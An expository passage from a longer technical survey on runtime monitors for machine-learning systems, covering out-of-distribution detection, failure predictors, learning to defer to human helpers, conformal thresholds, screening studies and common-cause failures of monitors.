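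Researchers tested what would happen if out-of-distribution detection, which flags unfamiliar inputs, worked perfectly. They paired three image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images each and ran two networks on every pairing, for 54 tests in total. Since they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a detector that flagged exactly those. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, this perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. It did worse on blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and on adversarial ones, which an attacker has altered to cause errors. In those tests it also rejected many images the network had classified correctly.

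The 7% depends on how many unfamiliar images a test contains. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 6% of familiar images and all unfamiliar ones. In a test with 10,000 of each, familiar images cause 600 of the 10,600 errors, so a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector misses about 6% of the errors. If only 1 image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a test of 10,000 images contains about 600 errors on familiar images and one on an unfamiliar image, and the same detector misses more than 99% of the errors.

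If a better classifier is wrong about only 1 familiar scene in 10,000, errors on familiar and unfamiliar scenes are equally common, and the perfect OOD detector catches half of all errors. OOD detection therefore matters more as the system it monitors improves on familiar inputs.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, which ranked differently at finding unfamiliar images than at finding errors. A good score on an out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmark is therefore a poor guide to which detector will catch the most errors.

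Their approach also suggests a way to build better monitors. One of the six, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags any input that falls outside them. A few misclassified training images can make these boxes much larger. Leaving such images out when drawing the boxes raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%.

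### Detectors that measure something else

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that an ordinary classifier is the wrong starting point for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because it learns only to distinguish between the classes it was trained on. In one experiment, a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks produced features for dogs that overlapped heavily with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance distinguished dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 54%, barely better than guessing.

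To measure how much information the features contain, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, though real detectors can't train on the unfamiliar ones. Its AUROC on unfamiliar images that resemble ImageNet pictures was still more than five points short of perfect, even with the largest network. The researchers call this remaining error irreducible, which seems too strong. A linear classifier can draw only a flat boundary, so a curved boundary or features from other layers might separate some of the remaining images.

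Real detectors also cannot identify which features matter. Keeping only the feature combinations that best revealed one set of unfamiliar images raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten points on average. But a selection that helped with one set made detection worse on others, so a designer would have to know in advance what the car would encounter.

Scores based on the classifier's uncertainty have a different weakness. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects and could have more than one correct label, so the classifier is uncertain about them even though they are familiar. The scores separated these pictures from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. The classifier was also about as confident on pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of its classes, as on familiar pictures.

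Uncertainty about ambiguous pictures is a flaw only if the aim is to detect unfamiliar inputs. A classifier that is uncertain between two labels is generally more likely to be wrong, so the same uncertainty can help predict failures.

The researchers also tested several remedies, including adding a class for "anything else". They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines. Outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of new objects but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of known objects. A car trained this way might notice more strange objects but recognise ordinary ones less well in rain or at night.

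Models disagree less with one another as training data accumulate, even about unfamiliar inputs, because fewer models fit all the data. In a test with three classes, using disagreement to detect unfamiliar inputs worked less well as the training set grew. That test varied only a network's last layer, and ensembles of whole networks may keep more of their disagreement.

### Whether unfamiliarity can be learned at all

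Better features would help with the dogs, but some of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied algorithms that learn only from labelled familiar examples. They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as it sees more examples, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

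There is a proof that no algorithm can always learn the best rule for detecting unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone if the unfamiliar inputs may be anything. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and unfamiliar inputs are equally common. If the unfamiliar inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1, the best rule flags everything above 0.9 and accepts some false alarms. If they all lie above 1, the best rule flags only numbers above 1. The training data contain only familiar inputs, so they are the same in both cases. The algorithm must therefore produce the same rule for both, and that rule will fall short in at least one.

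This example relies on familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapping. Even without overlap, learning to tell them apart is impossible for detectors of limited flexibility if there are infinitely many possible inputs. A sufficiently flexible network can learn to do so if the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for digital images. But that number is so large that we can infer little from this guarantee about training sets of a practical size.

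The theorems show that no detector can be guaranteed to work for every kind of unfamiliar input. They do not rule out a detector that handles only some kinds, or one that also learns from example outliers. They also do not apply to failure predictors that learn from labelled examples of right and wrong outputs, although these predictors are not guaranteed to work on inputs unlike their examples.

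### Comparing scores by the errors they catch

Researchers had long tested out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors and error detectors separately, on different tasks. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) evaluated both kinds of detector with the same set of tests. The images included wildlife photographs, tissue samples and everyday objects. Some were ordinary test images, while others were corrupted, showed new kinds of a known class, or belonged to no known class.

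Their measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), starts by ranking a classifier's $N$ predictions by confidence. It then accepts the most confident prediction, the top two, the top three and so on, and averages the error rates:

$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\text{errors among the } k \text{ most confident predictions}}{k}$$

A lower AURC is better. It is the average of the error rates for the most confident prediction, the two most confident, and so on until all predictions are included. Suppose one of five predictions is wrong. If it is the least confident, the error rates are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1/5, and the AURC is 4%. If it is the most confident, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and the AURC is 46%. A more accurate classifier also lowers the AURC, so it reflects how well the system prevents errors as well as how well it detects them.

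None of the published methods they tested beat the plain maximum softmax probability across the whole range. The table shows some of their AURC results for a transformer pre-trained on ImageNet:

| Test | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-100 images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, new kinds of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| House-number classifier shown CIFAR-10 objects | 5.3% | 4.9% |

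OOD methods did best only when the new classes were very different from the known ones. When the correct answer was still one of the known classes, softmax scores usually did much better. Jaeger and colleagues consider these cases more realistic. For a car, examples would include a familiar vehicle in fog or an unusual model of truck.

The softmax score also needs to be computed with enough precision. Computers usually store it with 32 bits, which can round very high confidences to exactly 1, making them indistinguishable. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC for separating errors from correct predictions from about 86% to 95%.

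Later work has questioned the measure more than the result. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises the AURC for giving too much weight to errors made with high confidence. Its alternative divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of predictions, accepted or not. In the example with five predictions, the two results become 4% and 20% instead of 4% and 46%.

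*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) again found that confidence detected errors better than distance did. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the softmax score separated errors from correct predictions with an AUROC of 92%, compared with 82% for a simple feature distance. Adding the distance to two confidence scores lowered their combined AUROC from 92% to 88%. The experiment used one network and no altered or unfamiliar images, so it is weak evidence about performance on the road.

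The difference between the two tasks also appears in image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. *Better than Average* (2026) compared ways to combine the pixels' uncertainties into one score per image. One method ranked low at detecting unfamiliar images but did well at detecting errors, especially where they clustered along the uncertain edges of objects.

### Learning to predict errors

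A failure predictor can also be a second model, trained on examples of the first model's right and wrong outputs. ConfidNet, an early design, is an extra network that estimates the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. In Jaeger and colleagues' tests, it did not work reliably beyond the kind of data its designers had proposed it for. On ordinary wildlife photographs, its AURC was 14%, compared with 6% for the plain softmax.

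Newer predictors use foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad data. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes one built to warn when the object detector YOLOv8 has overlooked a person. Confidence scores are little help here because the detector produces no output, and therefore no score, for a person it overlooks.

The predictor compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a foundation model trained on unlabelled images. It turns each set of features into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. During training, it learns to make the angle small when YOLOv8 has found everyone in a photograph and large when YOLOv8 has missed anyone. At run time, the predictor raises an alarm if the angle is large.

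YOLOv8 alone found 64.3% of the people in 2,693 test photographs. With the predictor's threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the photographs the predictor accepted. The predictor raised this figure by removing photographs, which something else would then have to handle, and did not improve YOLOv8. Some of the gain may come from rejecting crowds, because a photograph of twenty people is more likely to include a missed person than a photograph of two.

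Three OOD detectors did barely better than chance at separating safe photographs from unsafe ones, with AUROCs of 53 to 54%, compared with 93% for the predictor. The photographs were familiar, so measuring unfamiliarity gave little indication of which ones would cause errors.

The comparison is uneven because the predictor learned from labelled failures and the OOD detectors did not. A simpler model that learned from the same labels but used only DINO's features reached 69.1%, compared with the predictor's 84.5% on the same measure. Another that used both DINO's and YOLOv8's features, but not the angle, reached 83.7%. Most of the gain over the OOD detectors therefore seems to come from combining the labels with YOLOv8's own features, and comparing angles adds little.

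Zimmermann and colleagues then tested the predictor on cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade figures, tattoos and scenes in bad weather. On average, YOLOv8 found 34.2% of the people in the images the predictor accepted, compared with 29.1% in all images and 32.8% in those the best OOD detector accepted. They claim in their conclusion to reach 85% on new kinds of image as well, but their own results contradict this. In bad weather, the test closest to driving, the predictor raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%.

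The design is supposed to raise an alarm by default, since two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always nearly at right angles. But unfamiliar images do not necessarily produce random lists. YOLOv8 found only 19.3% of the people in the cartoons that the predictor accepted as safe.

Such predictors are limited mainly because they learn from known failures. Good systems also make few errors to learn from. One of Guérin and colleagues' networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images. Engineers can collect more errors by running the system on new data, but these still cover only the kinds of failure that have already happened. The same limit applies to predictors trained on past interventions by safety drivers or on a robot's earlier failures.

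### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

OOD detectors and failure predictors have different gaps, so engineers may want to use both. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, did this for a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Guérin is one of the co-authors. They tested three monitors, which can run one after another:

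- The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the operational design domain, such as a distance of at most three nautical miles from the runway.
- An OOD detector measures the image's brightness, saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and flags values that are extreme compared with the training images.
- An error monitor checks the network's features for each runway it reports, and flags those outside the boxes drawn around correct detections during training.

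The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. Dario and colleagues counted an output as wrong if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there. The table gives their results as shares of all images, except for the last column, which follows from the others:

| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
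|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD detector | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Error monitor | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors removed nearly half of the wrong outputs, but mostly because they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting that many at random would have removed 8.2 percentage points of error, compared with the monitors' 9.7. The error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The error monitor alone achieved most of this improvement while rejecting about 11% of images.

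The results changed when Dario and colleagues added noise, blur, fog or extra brightness to the images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The OOD detector rejected every image, while the error monitor caught only 4.7 of those 81.6 percentage points. One likely reason is that the error monitor examines only the runways the network reports, so it has nothing to check when noise makes the network miss the runway.

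In the heaviest fog, the network was still right on 71% of images, but the OOD detector rejected 95% of them. The detector also missed most of the errors caused by moderate frosted blur, catching 6 of the 39 percentage points. Dario and colleagues accept many rejections in such conditions because the conditions are rare, but they conclude that monitors like these still reject too many good outputs for safety-critical use.

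## How a system decides whether to ask for help

Whether a system should ask for help depends on both its chance of being wrong and how much harm an error would do. A 5% chance of hitting a pedestrian is unacceptable, even though the same chance of misjudging a parking space is tolerable. Deferral means passing a decision to a person or another system instead of acting. It is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents outweighs its drawbacks, and the helper can be wrong too.

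### The rule that follows from the costs

Chow (1957) worked out an early version of the rule for machines that read printed characters. He gave a weight to each kind of error, to a refusal to answer and to a correct reading, then looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out the standard modern form, in which an error has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of $c$. The system should refuse whenever its highest class probability is at most $1-c$.

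That form leaves out what happens after the refusal. Let $p$ be the probability that the system is wrong, $q$ the probability that the helper is wrong, $L$ the cost of an error and $c$ the cost of asking. Acting costs $pL$ on average and asking costs $c+qL$, so the system should ask when

$$pL>c+qL,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{c}{L}+q$$

If an error means a loss of 100, asking for help means a loss of 2, and the helper is wrong 1% of the time, the average loss from asking is 2 + 1 = 3. The system should ask whenever its chance of error is above 3%. The threshold would be 21% if an error meant a loss of only 10, and 1.02%, barely above the helper's error rate, if it meant a loss of 10,000. When the loss from an error is very large, the loss from asking hardly matters, and the system should ask whenever the helper is more reliable than it is.

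The penalty for asking includes any harm done while the system waits, such as a stopped car blocking a junction, so it rises when helpers are busy. If it rose from 2 to 10 during a blackout, the threshold would rise from 3% to 11%.

The rule also requires an accurate estimate of $p$. A system that estimates a 1% chance of error when the true chance is 10% does not ask for help, and loses 10 on average instead of 3. A system that makes the opposite mistake, estimating 10% when the true chance is 1%, asks and loses only 3 instead of 1. With these numbers, a needless request wastes at most 3, while failing to ask when it should can waste up to 97. Needless requests can still do more damage in total if they are much more common.

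*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposed a separate threshold for each class, which would help a system that is overconfident about cyclists but not about cars.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, that a confidence score often only needs to rank cases correctly, even if its probabilities are inaccurate. If every case reported as a 1% risk is really a 10% risk, engineers can discover this from past cases and move the threshold. But if a reported 1% means 1% on familiar roads and 10% on unfamiliar ones, no single threshold suits both.

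### Choosing how much to hand over

The threshold also determines how much of the work the system does itself. Its coverage is the share of cases it handles, and its selective risk is the error rate among them. If $g(x)$ is 1 when the system acts and 0 when it asks, and $\ell(x)$ is 1 when its output is wrong and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{coverage}=\mathbb{E}[g(x)],\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(x)\,g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

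Changing the threshold moves the system along a risk-coverage curve, which Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener analysed in their 2010 work on selective classification. The AURC described earlier averages the risk along this curve, but a working system operates at one point on it. The table shows how the costs used earlier determine the best point for an invented system with 1,000 cases.

| Coverage | Errors by the system | Cost of those errors | Cost of asking | Total cost |
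|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 18 | 1,800 | 300 | 2,100 |
| 80% | 12 | 1,200 | 600 | 1,800 |
| 70% | 10 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,900 |

Lowering coverage from 90% to 80% hands over 100 more cases, of which the system would have got 6 wrong. That error rate is above the 3% threshold, so handing them over is worthwhile. The system would get only 2 of the next 100 cases wrong, which is below the threshold, so it should keep those. The decision depends on the error rate among the additional cases being considered for handover, rather than the average across all the cases the system handles.

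A risk-coverage curve applies only to cases like those used to draw it, so a curve measured on dry roads is a poor guide to performance in snow. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that the test data must represent the conditions of use, including examples of whatever the system is supposed to reject.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also showed that a system can avoid all errors in the cases it accepts, provided that one rule in a known set of candidates is always right. The system keeps every candidate that fits the training data and answers only where all of them agree. The right rule is among them, so a unanimous answer must be correct, although the system may have to refuse often.

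### What the helper is good at

The table assumed a helper who is equally reliable on every case. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel argued in 2018 that a system should learn to defer, which means learning where the helper is likely to be right as well as where it is likely to be wrong itself. Two invented tasks show the difference, again with an error cost of 100 and a help cost of 2:

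| Task | System wrong | Helper wrong | Cost of acting | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying an object on a dark road | 10% | 12% | 10 | 14 |
| Reading a police officer's hand signals | 4% | 0.5% | 4 | 2.5 |

Suppose a system is less confident about driving on a dark road than about interpreting hand signals. A remote helper might do badly on the dark road because, as Koopman notes, video quality can be poor at night, so the system should ask only about the hand signals. If it considered only its own confidence, it would be more likely to ask about the dark road.

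Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train such a system from recorded cases. Each record contains an input $x$, the correct answer $y$ and the expert's decision $m$. They give the classifier one extra output, meaning "defer", and in the basic version minimise

$$-\log p_y(x)\;-\;\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

The term on the left is the ordinary training loss. The term on the right counts only when the expert was right, and it pushes up the defer output in those cases. Suppose that, for a given input, class $k$ is correct with probability $\eta_k$ and the expert is right with probability $e$. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training leads to

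$$p_k=\frac{\eta_k}{1+e},\qquad p_{\text{defer}}=\frac{e}{1+e}$$

The defer output is the largest exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the network's best guess. If the best guess is right 90% of the time and the expert 96%, the output for the best guess is 0.46 and the defer output is 0.49, so the system defers.

This version has no penalty for using the expert's time. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes a more general penalty for asking, which is $\alpha$ if the expert is wrong, plus $\beta$ for every request. With $\alpha=100$ and $\beta=2$, it matches the penalty for asking in the rule above.

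According to Hendrickx and colleagues, training the classifier and the deferral rule together also lets the classifier specialise in the cases it will keep. But joint training requires a method built for that particular combination, and it usually takes more computation. The records also reflect particular experts, so a rule trained on one team's decisions may suit another team badly. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses cases where the experts change.

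### Deferral in medical screening

Hospitals often can't retrain a diagnostic system they have bought, because regulations or intellectual property rights prevent them from modifying it. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues therefore built CoDoC, a separate model that uses only the diagnostic system's confidence score to decide whether to accept the system's answer or pass the image to clinicians (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023).

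CoDoC learns from past cases with known outcomes. At each confidence score, it estimates how often the clinicians were right, separately for patients with and without the disease. It smooths these estimates because few cancers occur at any one score. It then defers to the clinicians at the scores where they do better than the AI.

The main test used stored mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Two readers normally examine each image there, and a third may settle the result. When CoDoC was used to choose which images went through this process, the detection rate was similar, at 68.3% of cancers compared with 67.6% when every image did. False alarms fell from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer, and human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

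Deferral with CoDoC improved on three of five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. The other two were much better than the radiologists, and Dvijotham and colleagues showed that even a confidence-based deferral rule tuned on the test images could hardly improve on those two systems.

The researchers also tested a diagnostic system on women from a US population that it had not trained on. The system became less accurate, but with CoDoC it detected 6.9 percentage points more of the cancers than the human readers did. This is encouraging for hospitals but less so for cars, because CoDoC had trained on local cases with known outcomes, and a car has no such cases when it meets a situation for the first time. The whole study was a simulation that reused recorded decisions. Clinicians might read cases differently if they knew that a machine had passed them only the hard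 ones.

Newer studies have tested deferral in live screening. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study of 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. Images the AI rated low risk counted as normal without human reading, and radiologists read the rest twice with AI support. According to the abstract reproduced by the Institut national du cancer (2026), radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and detected cancers rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women.

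The share of women recalled for further tests also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. AuntMinnie reported that this increase met the study's criterion for being no worse than standard practice, but the abstract contradicts that.

A detection rate does not include cancers missed in images that nobody read. A Swedish trial got closer to measuring missed cancers by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal result and before the next screening. The trial randomly assigned over 100,000 women to standard screening or to a version in which AI sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

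ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. With about 50,000 women in each group, the difference is around ten cancers and could be due to chance. In both studies the AI also helped radiologists read the images, so the results don't isolate the effect of deferral.

### A guarantee from past cases

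Conformal prediction uses past cases to set a threshold with a mathematical guarantee, even if the network's confidences are inaccurate. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the method, and robotics researchers have since used it to decide when a robot should ask about an unclear instruction. For a classifier, it works as follows:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled cases that the network did not train on, for example 99.
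2. For each case, compute a score for how badly the correct answer fits, such as $s=1-p_y(x)$.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate $\alpha$, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$. With 99 cases and a rate of 5%, this is the 95th score.
4. For a new input, list every answer whose score is at most $\hat q$.
5. Act if the list contains exactly one answer, and ask for help otherwise.

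If $\hat q$ is 0.80, the list includes every class with a probability of at least 20%. A car that gives "pedestrian" 97% acts on that answer. If it gives "pedestrian" 70% and "cyclist" 25%, both are on the list and it asks for help.

The list is guaranteed to contain the correct answer at least 95% of the time, assuming that the 99 past cases and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. This assumption is called exchangeability. It means that the score of the new case's correct answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The score therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, which would put the correct answer on the list.

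This 95% is an average over all cases. If 90% of trips take place by day, the list could contain the correct answer on 97% of day trips but only 77% of night trips. The guarantee also does not apply separately to the cases in which the system acts without asking for help. If 80% of the lists contain a single answer and all the failures occur among them, the system is wrong in 5/80, or 6.25%, of those cases.

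Unfamiliar situations violate exchangeability. If the past cases all come from dry roads, a case from the first snowfall is not a draw from the same collection, and its score may well be higher than all of theirs. If the network gives 99% to the wrong class in the snow, the list contains only that class, and the car acts without asking. Conformal prediction therefore does not protect against the overconfidence described earlier.

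Some variants relax the assumption. With one, engineers who know that snow will become three times as common can give snowy past cases more weight, provided they have some. Another adjusts the threshold as the system learns whether its earlier lists were right. This can keep the long-run failure rate near the target, but some failures happen before the threshold has adapted.

Engineers can also use the method to set the threshold of an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. The detector compares a new input's unfamiliarity score with the scores of familiar cases and raises an alarm if it ranks in the top 5%. This limits false alarms to about 5% of familiar inputs, because these inputs satisfy the assumption, but it does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs the detector misses.

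### Learning from a mentor

A system can also come to need less help by remembering the answers it gets. Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh formalised this in 2008 with their "knows what it knows" framework. For each input, the learner must either give an answer or return "I don't know", in which case it receives the correct answer, possibly with some noise. The answers it gives must all be accurate to within a margin $\varepsilon$, except with a small probability $\delta$. The number of times it returns "I don't know" must stay below a limit that grows only moderately with the difficulty of the task and the precision required.

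For example, a car might have to learn the depth at which a flooded road becomes impassable, which is some whole number of centimetres from 1 to 100. The car keeps track of every depth that is still possible. It judges whether a road is passable only when all of those depths give the same answer, so it is never wrong. Otherwise it asks for help, and each reply rules out at least one depth, so it asks at most 99 times.

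A learner that always followed the majority of the remaining candidates would make at most six mistakes if it were told the correct answer each time, because every mistake eliminates at least half of them. But any of those mistakes could put the car in deep water. The cautious learner avoids them by asking many more questions. Its guarantee fails if the true rule is not among the candidates, since they may then all give the same wrong answer.

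Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, accept some wrong actions but try to keep the total risk of disaster low. At each step $t$, an agent receives an input $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows it the action $\pi^m(x_t)$. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the probability of avoiding it throughout is the product of the payoffs. The agent's regret is how far it falls short of the mentor:

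$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\bigl(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\bigr)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people find out whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It has to rely on local generalisation, the assumption that the mentor's action for one input is almost as safe for a similar input:

$$\bigl|\mu_t\bigl(x,\pi^m(x)\bigr)-\mu_t\bigl(x,\pi^m(x')\bigr)\bigr|\le\kappa\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

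This assumption is not enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help falls towards zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own right action, so that asking in one section gives no information about the others. Consider a million steps spread evenly over 10,000 sections, with $\kappa=1$ and only 1,000 questions. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess between two actions there. It guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps, and each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about 1 in 77,000.

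The agent can succeed if it knows a simple enough set of policies that includes the mentor's. In one version of this condition, the set has a finite VC dimension $d$, which measures how many different patterns of behaviour the set can produce. The inputs must also not be too concentrated in small regions, and a number $\sigma$ measures this concentration.

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm gives each policy a weight and updates the weights after questions asked at random. Before it acts on the policy it has selected, it looks for a similar earlier input for which the mentor took the same action. If it finds none, it asks. This step is a simple OOD detector, and it ensures that any single mistake carries little risk. For two possible actions and inputs described by $n$ numbers, the expected regret and the expected share of steps with a question (the number of questions $Q_T$ divided by $T$)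 satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\in O\!\left(\frac{d\kappa\log T}{\sigma\,T^{2a}}\right),\qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[Q_T]}{T}\in O\!\left(\frac{D^n+(d/\sigma)\log T}{T^{a}}\right),\qquad a=\frac{1}{4n+2}$$

where $D$ is the greatest distance between any two inputs. If $D$ stays bounded, both the regret and the share of steps with a question approach zero, but they may do so extremely slowly. With one number per input and logarithms ignored, halving the bound on the share of questions takes 64 times as many steps. With ten numbers, it takes about 4 trillion times as many. The algorithm may do better than its bounds, but they promise little for inputs as complex as camera images.

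Local generalisation can also fail in traffic. In Koopman's example of the person with a hand on a stop sign, two scenes can look almost identical but require different actions depending on whether the pole is fixed. Local generalisation holds only if the system measures similarity with features that reflect this difference. The theory also assumes a mentor who answers immediately and is almost always safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use AI for that application.

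### The incentive not to ask

These methods help only if the people who set the threshold want the lowest total cost, and a company may have other priorities. Koopman argues that robotaxis become profitable only when each one needs little enough human attention, which helps explain the pressure to minimise requests.

Such pressure has the same effect as adding a penalty to each request. In the original example, a penalty of 5 would raise the threshold from 3% to 8%. At a 7% chance of error, the system would then act and lose 7 on average, instead of asking and losing 3. In the coverage table, raising coverage from 80% to 90% would halve the number of requests and add six errors per 1,000 cases. Serious errors are much rarer on real roads, so a company could notice the fall in requests within days but the extra crashes only after years.

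Some research measures have a similar bias. Hendrickx and colleagues describe one that compares the error rate among the cases a system hands over with the error rate overall, and they point out that it favours systems that hand over very few. In the coverage table, the system would have been wrong on 32% of the cases it hands over at 90% coverage and 19% of those at 80%. On this measure, 90% coverage therefore scores better, although 80% has the lower total cost. Language model tests that give no credit for declining to answer also reward guessing.

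Penalising only errors would create the opposite problem, because the system's safest choice would be to ask about everything, which would overwhelm its helpers. A balanced target has to count both needless requests and missed ones. Requests leave a record, but a miss that causes no accident may go unnoticed unless someone reviews cases in which the system did not ask. This review needs a large sample, because if 1 in 10,000 of those cases needed help, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 90% of the time.

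## When the failure detector itself fails

A driving system needs a monitor because it can be wrong without any internal sign of error. The monitor can fail in the same way, for example by scoring a flooded road as familiar or passing a faulty output. A second monitor could check the first, but it could also fail silently, and so could a third. Adding a person does not remove the problem, since a driver can be inattentive and a remote helper can be mistaken. How much this matters in practice depends mainly on whether the layers fail at the same time.

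### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose a system fails in 1 situation in 10,000 and its monitor misses 1 failure in 100. If the misses are unrelated to what caused the failures, 1 situation in a million ends in an uncaught failure.

Now suppose that 20% of the failures have a cause that also blinds the monitor. Both might have learned from data without anyone in bright yellow clothing, for example, so the system overlooks a road worker and the monitor finds nothing odd. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats both a component and the monitor meant to catch its errors. In a million situations the system fails 100 times. The monitor misses all 20 failures with a shared cause and 1% of the other 80, which makes 20.8. If $p$ is the system's failure rate, $m$ the monitor's ordinary miss rate and $\beta$ the share of failures with a shared cause, the rate of uncaught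 failures is

$$u=p\,\bigl[\beta+(1-\beta)\,m\bigr]$$

The table shows what various improvements would achieve.

| Design | Uncaught failures per million situations |
|---|---|
| One monitor, no shared causes | 1 |
| One monitor, 20% shared causes | 20.8 |
| The same, with a monitor that misses only 1 in 1,000 of the other failures | 20.1 |
| The same, with a second monitor that has the same blind spot | 20.0 |
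| One monitor, shared causes cut to 10% | 10.9 |
| 20% shared causes, with a second monitor that catches 99% of whatever the first one misses | 0.2 |

Improving the monitor or adding another one like it barely helps while the system and its monitor still share causes of failure. Removing half of those shared causes helps far more, and using a monitor with different blind spots helps even more.

### Do separate designs fail separately?

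Engineers have long protected hardware by duplicating it. This works well against wear, because two pumps rarely wear out in the same hour. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this does not automatically hold for software, whose failures come from design faults, which every copy of a program shares.

N-version programming tries to avoid this by having separate teams write programs from the same specification and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. Knight and Leveson tested its central assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each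 other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment.

In a million further tests, six of the programs never failed and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at the rates observed, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer overlooked one of those two cases.

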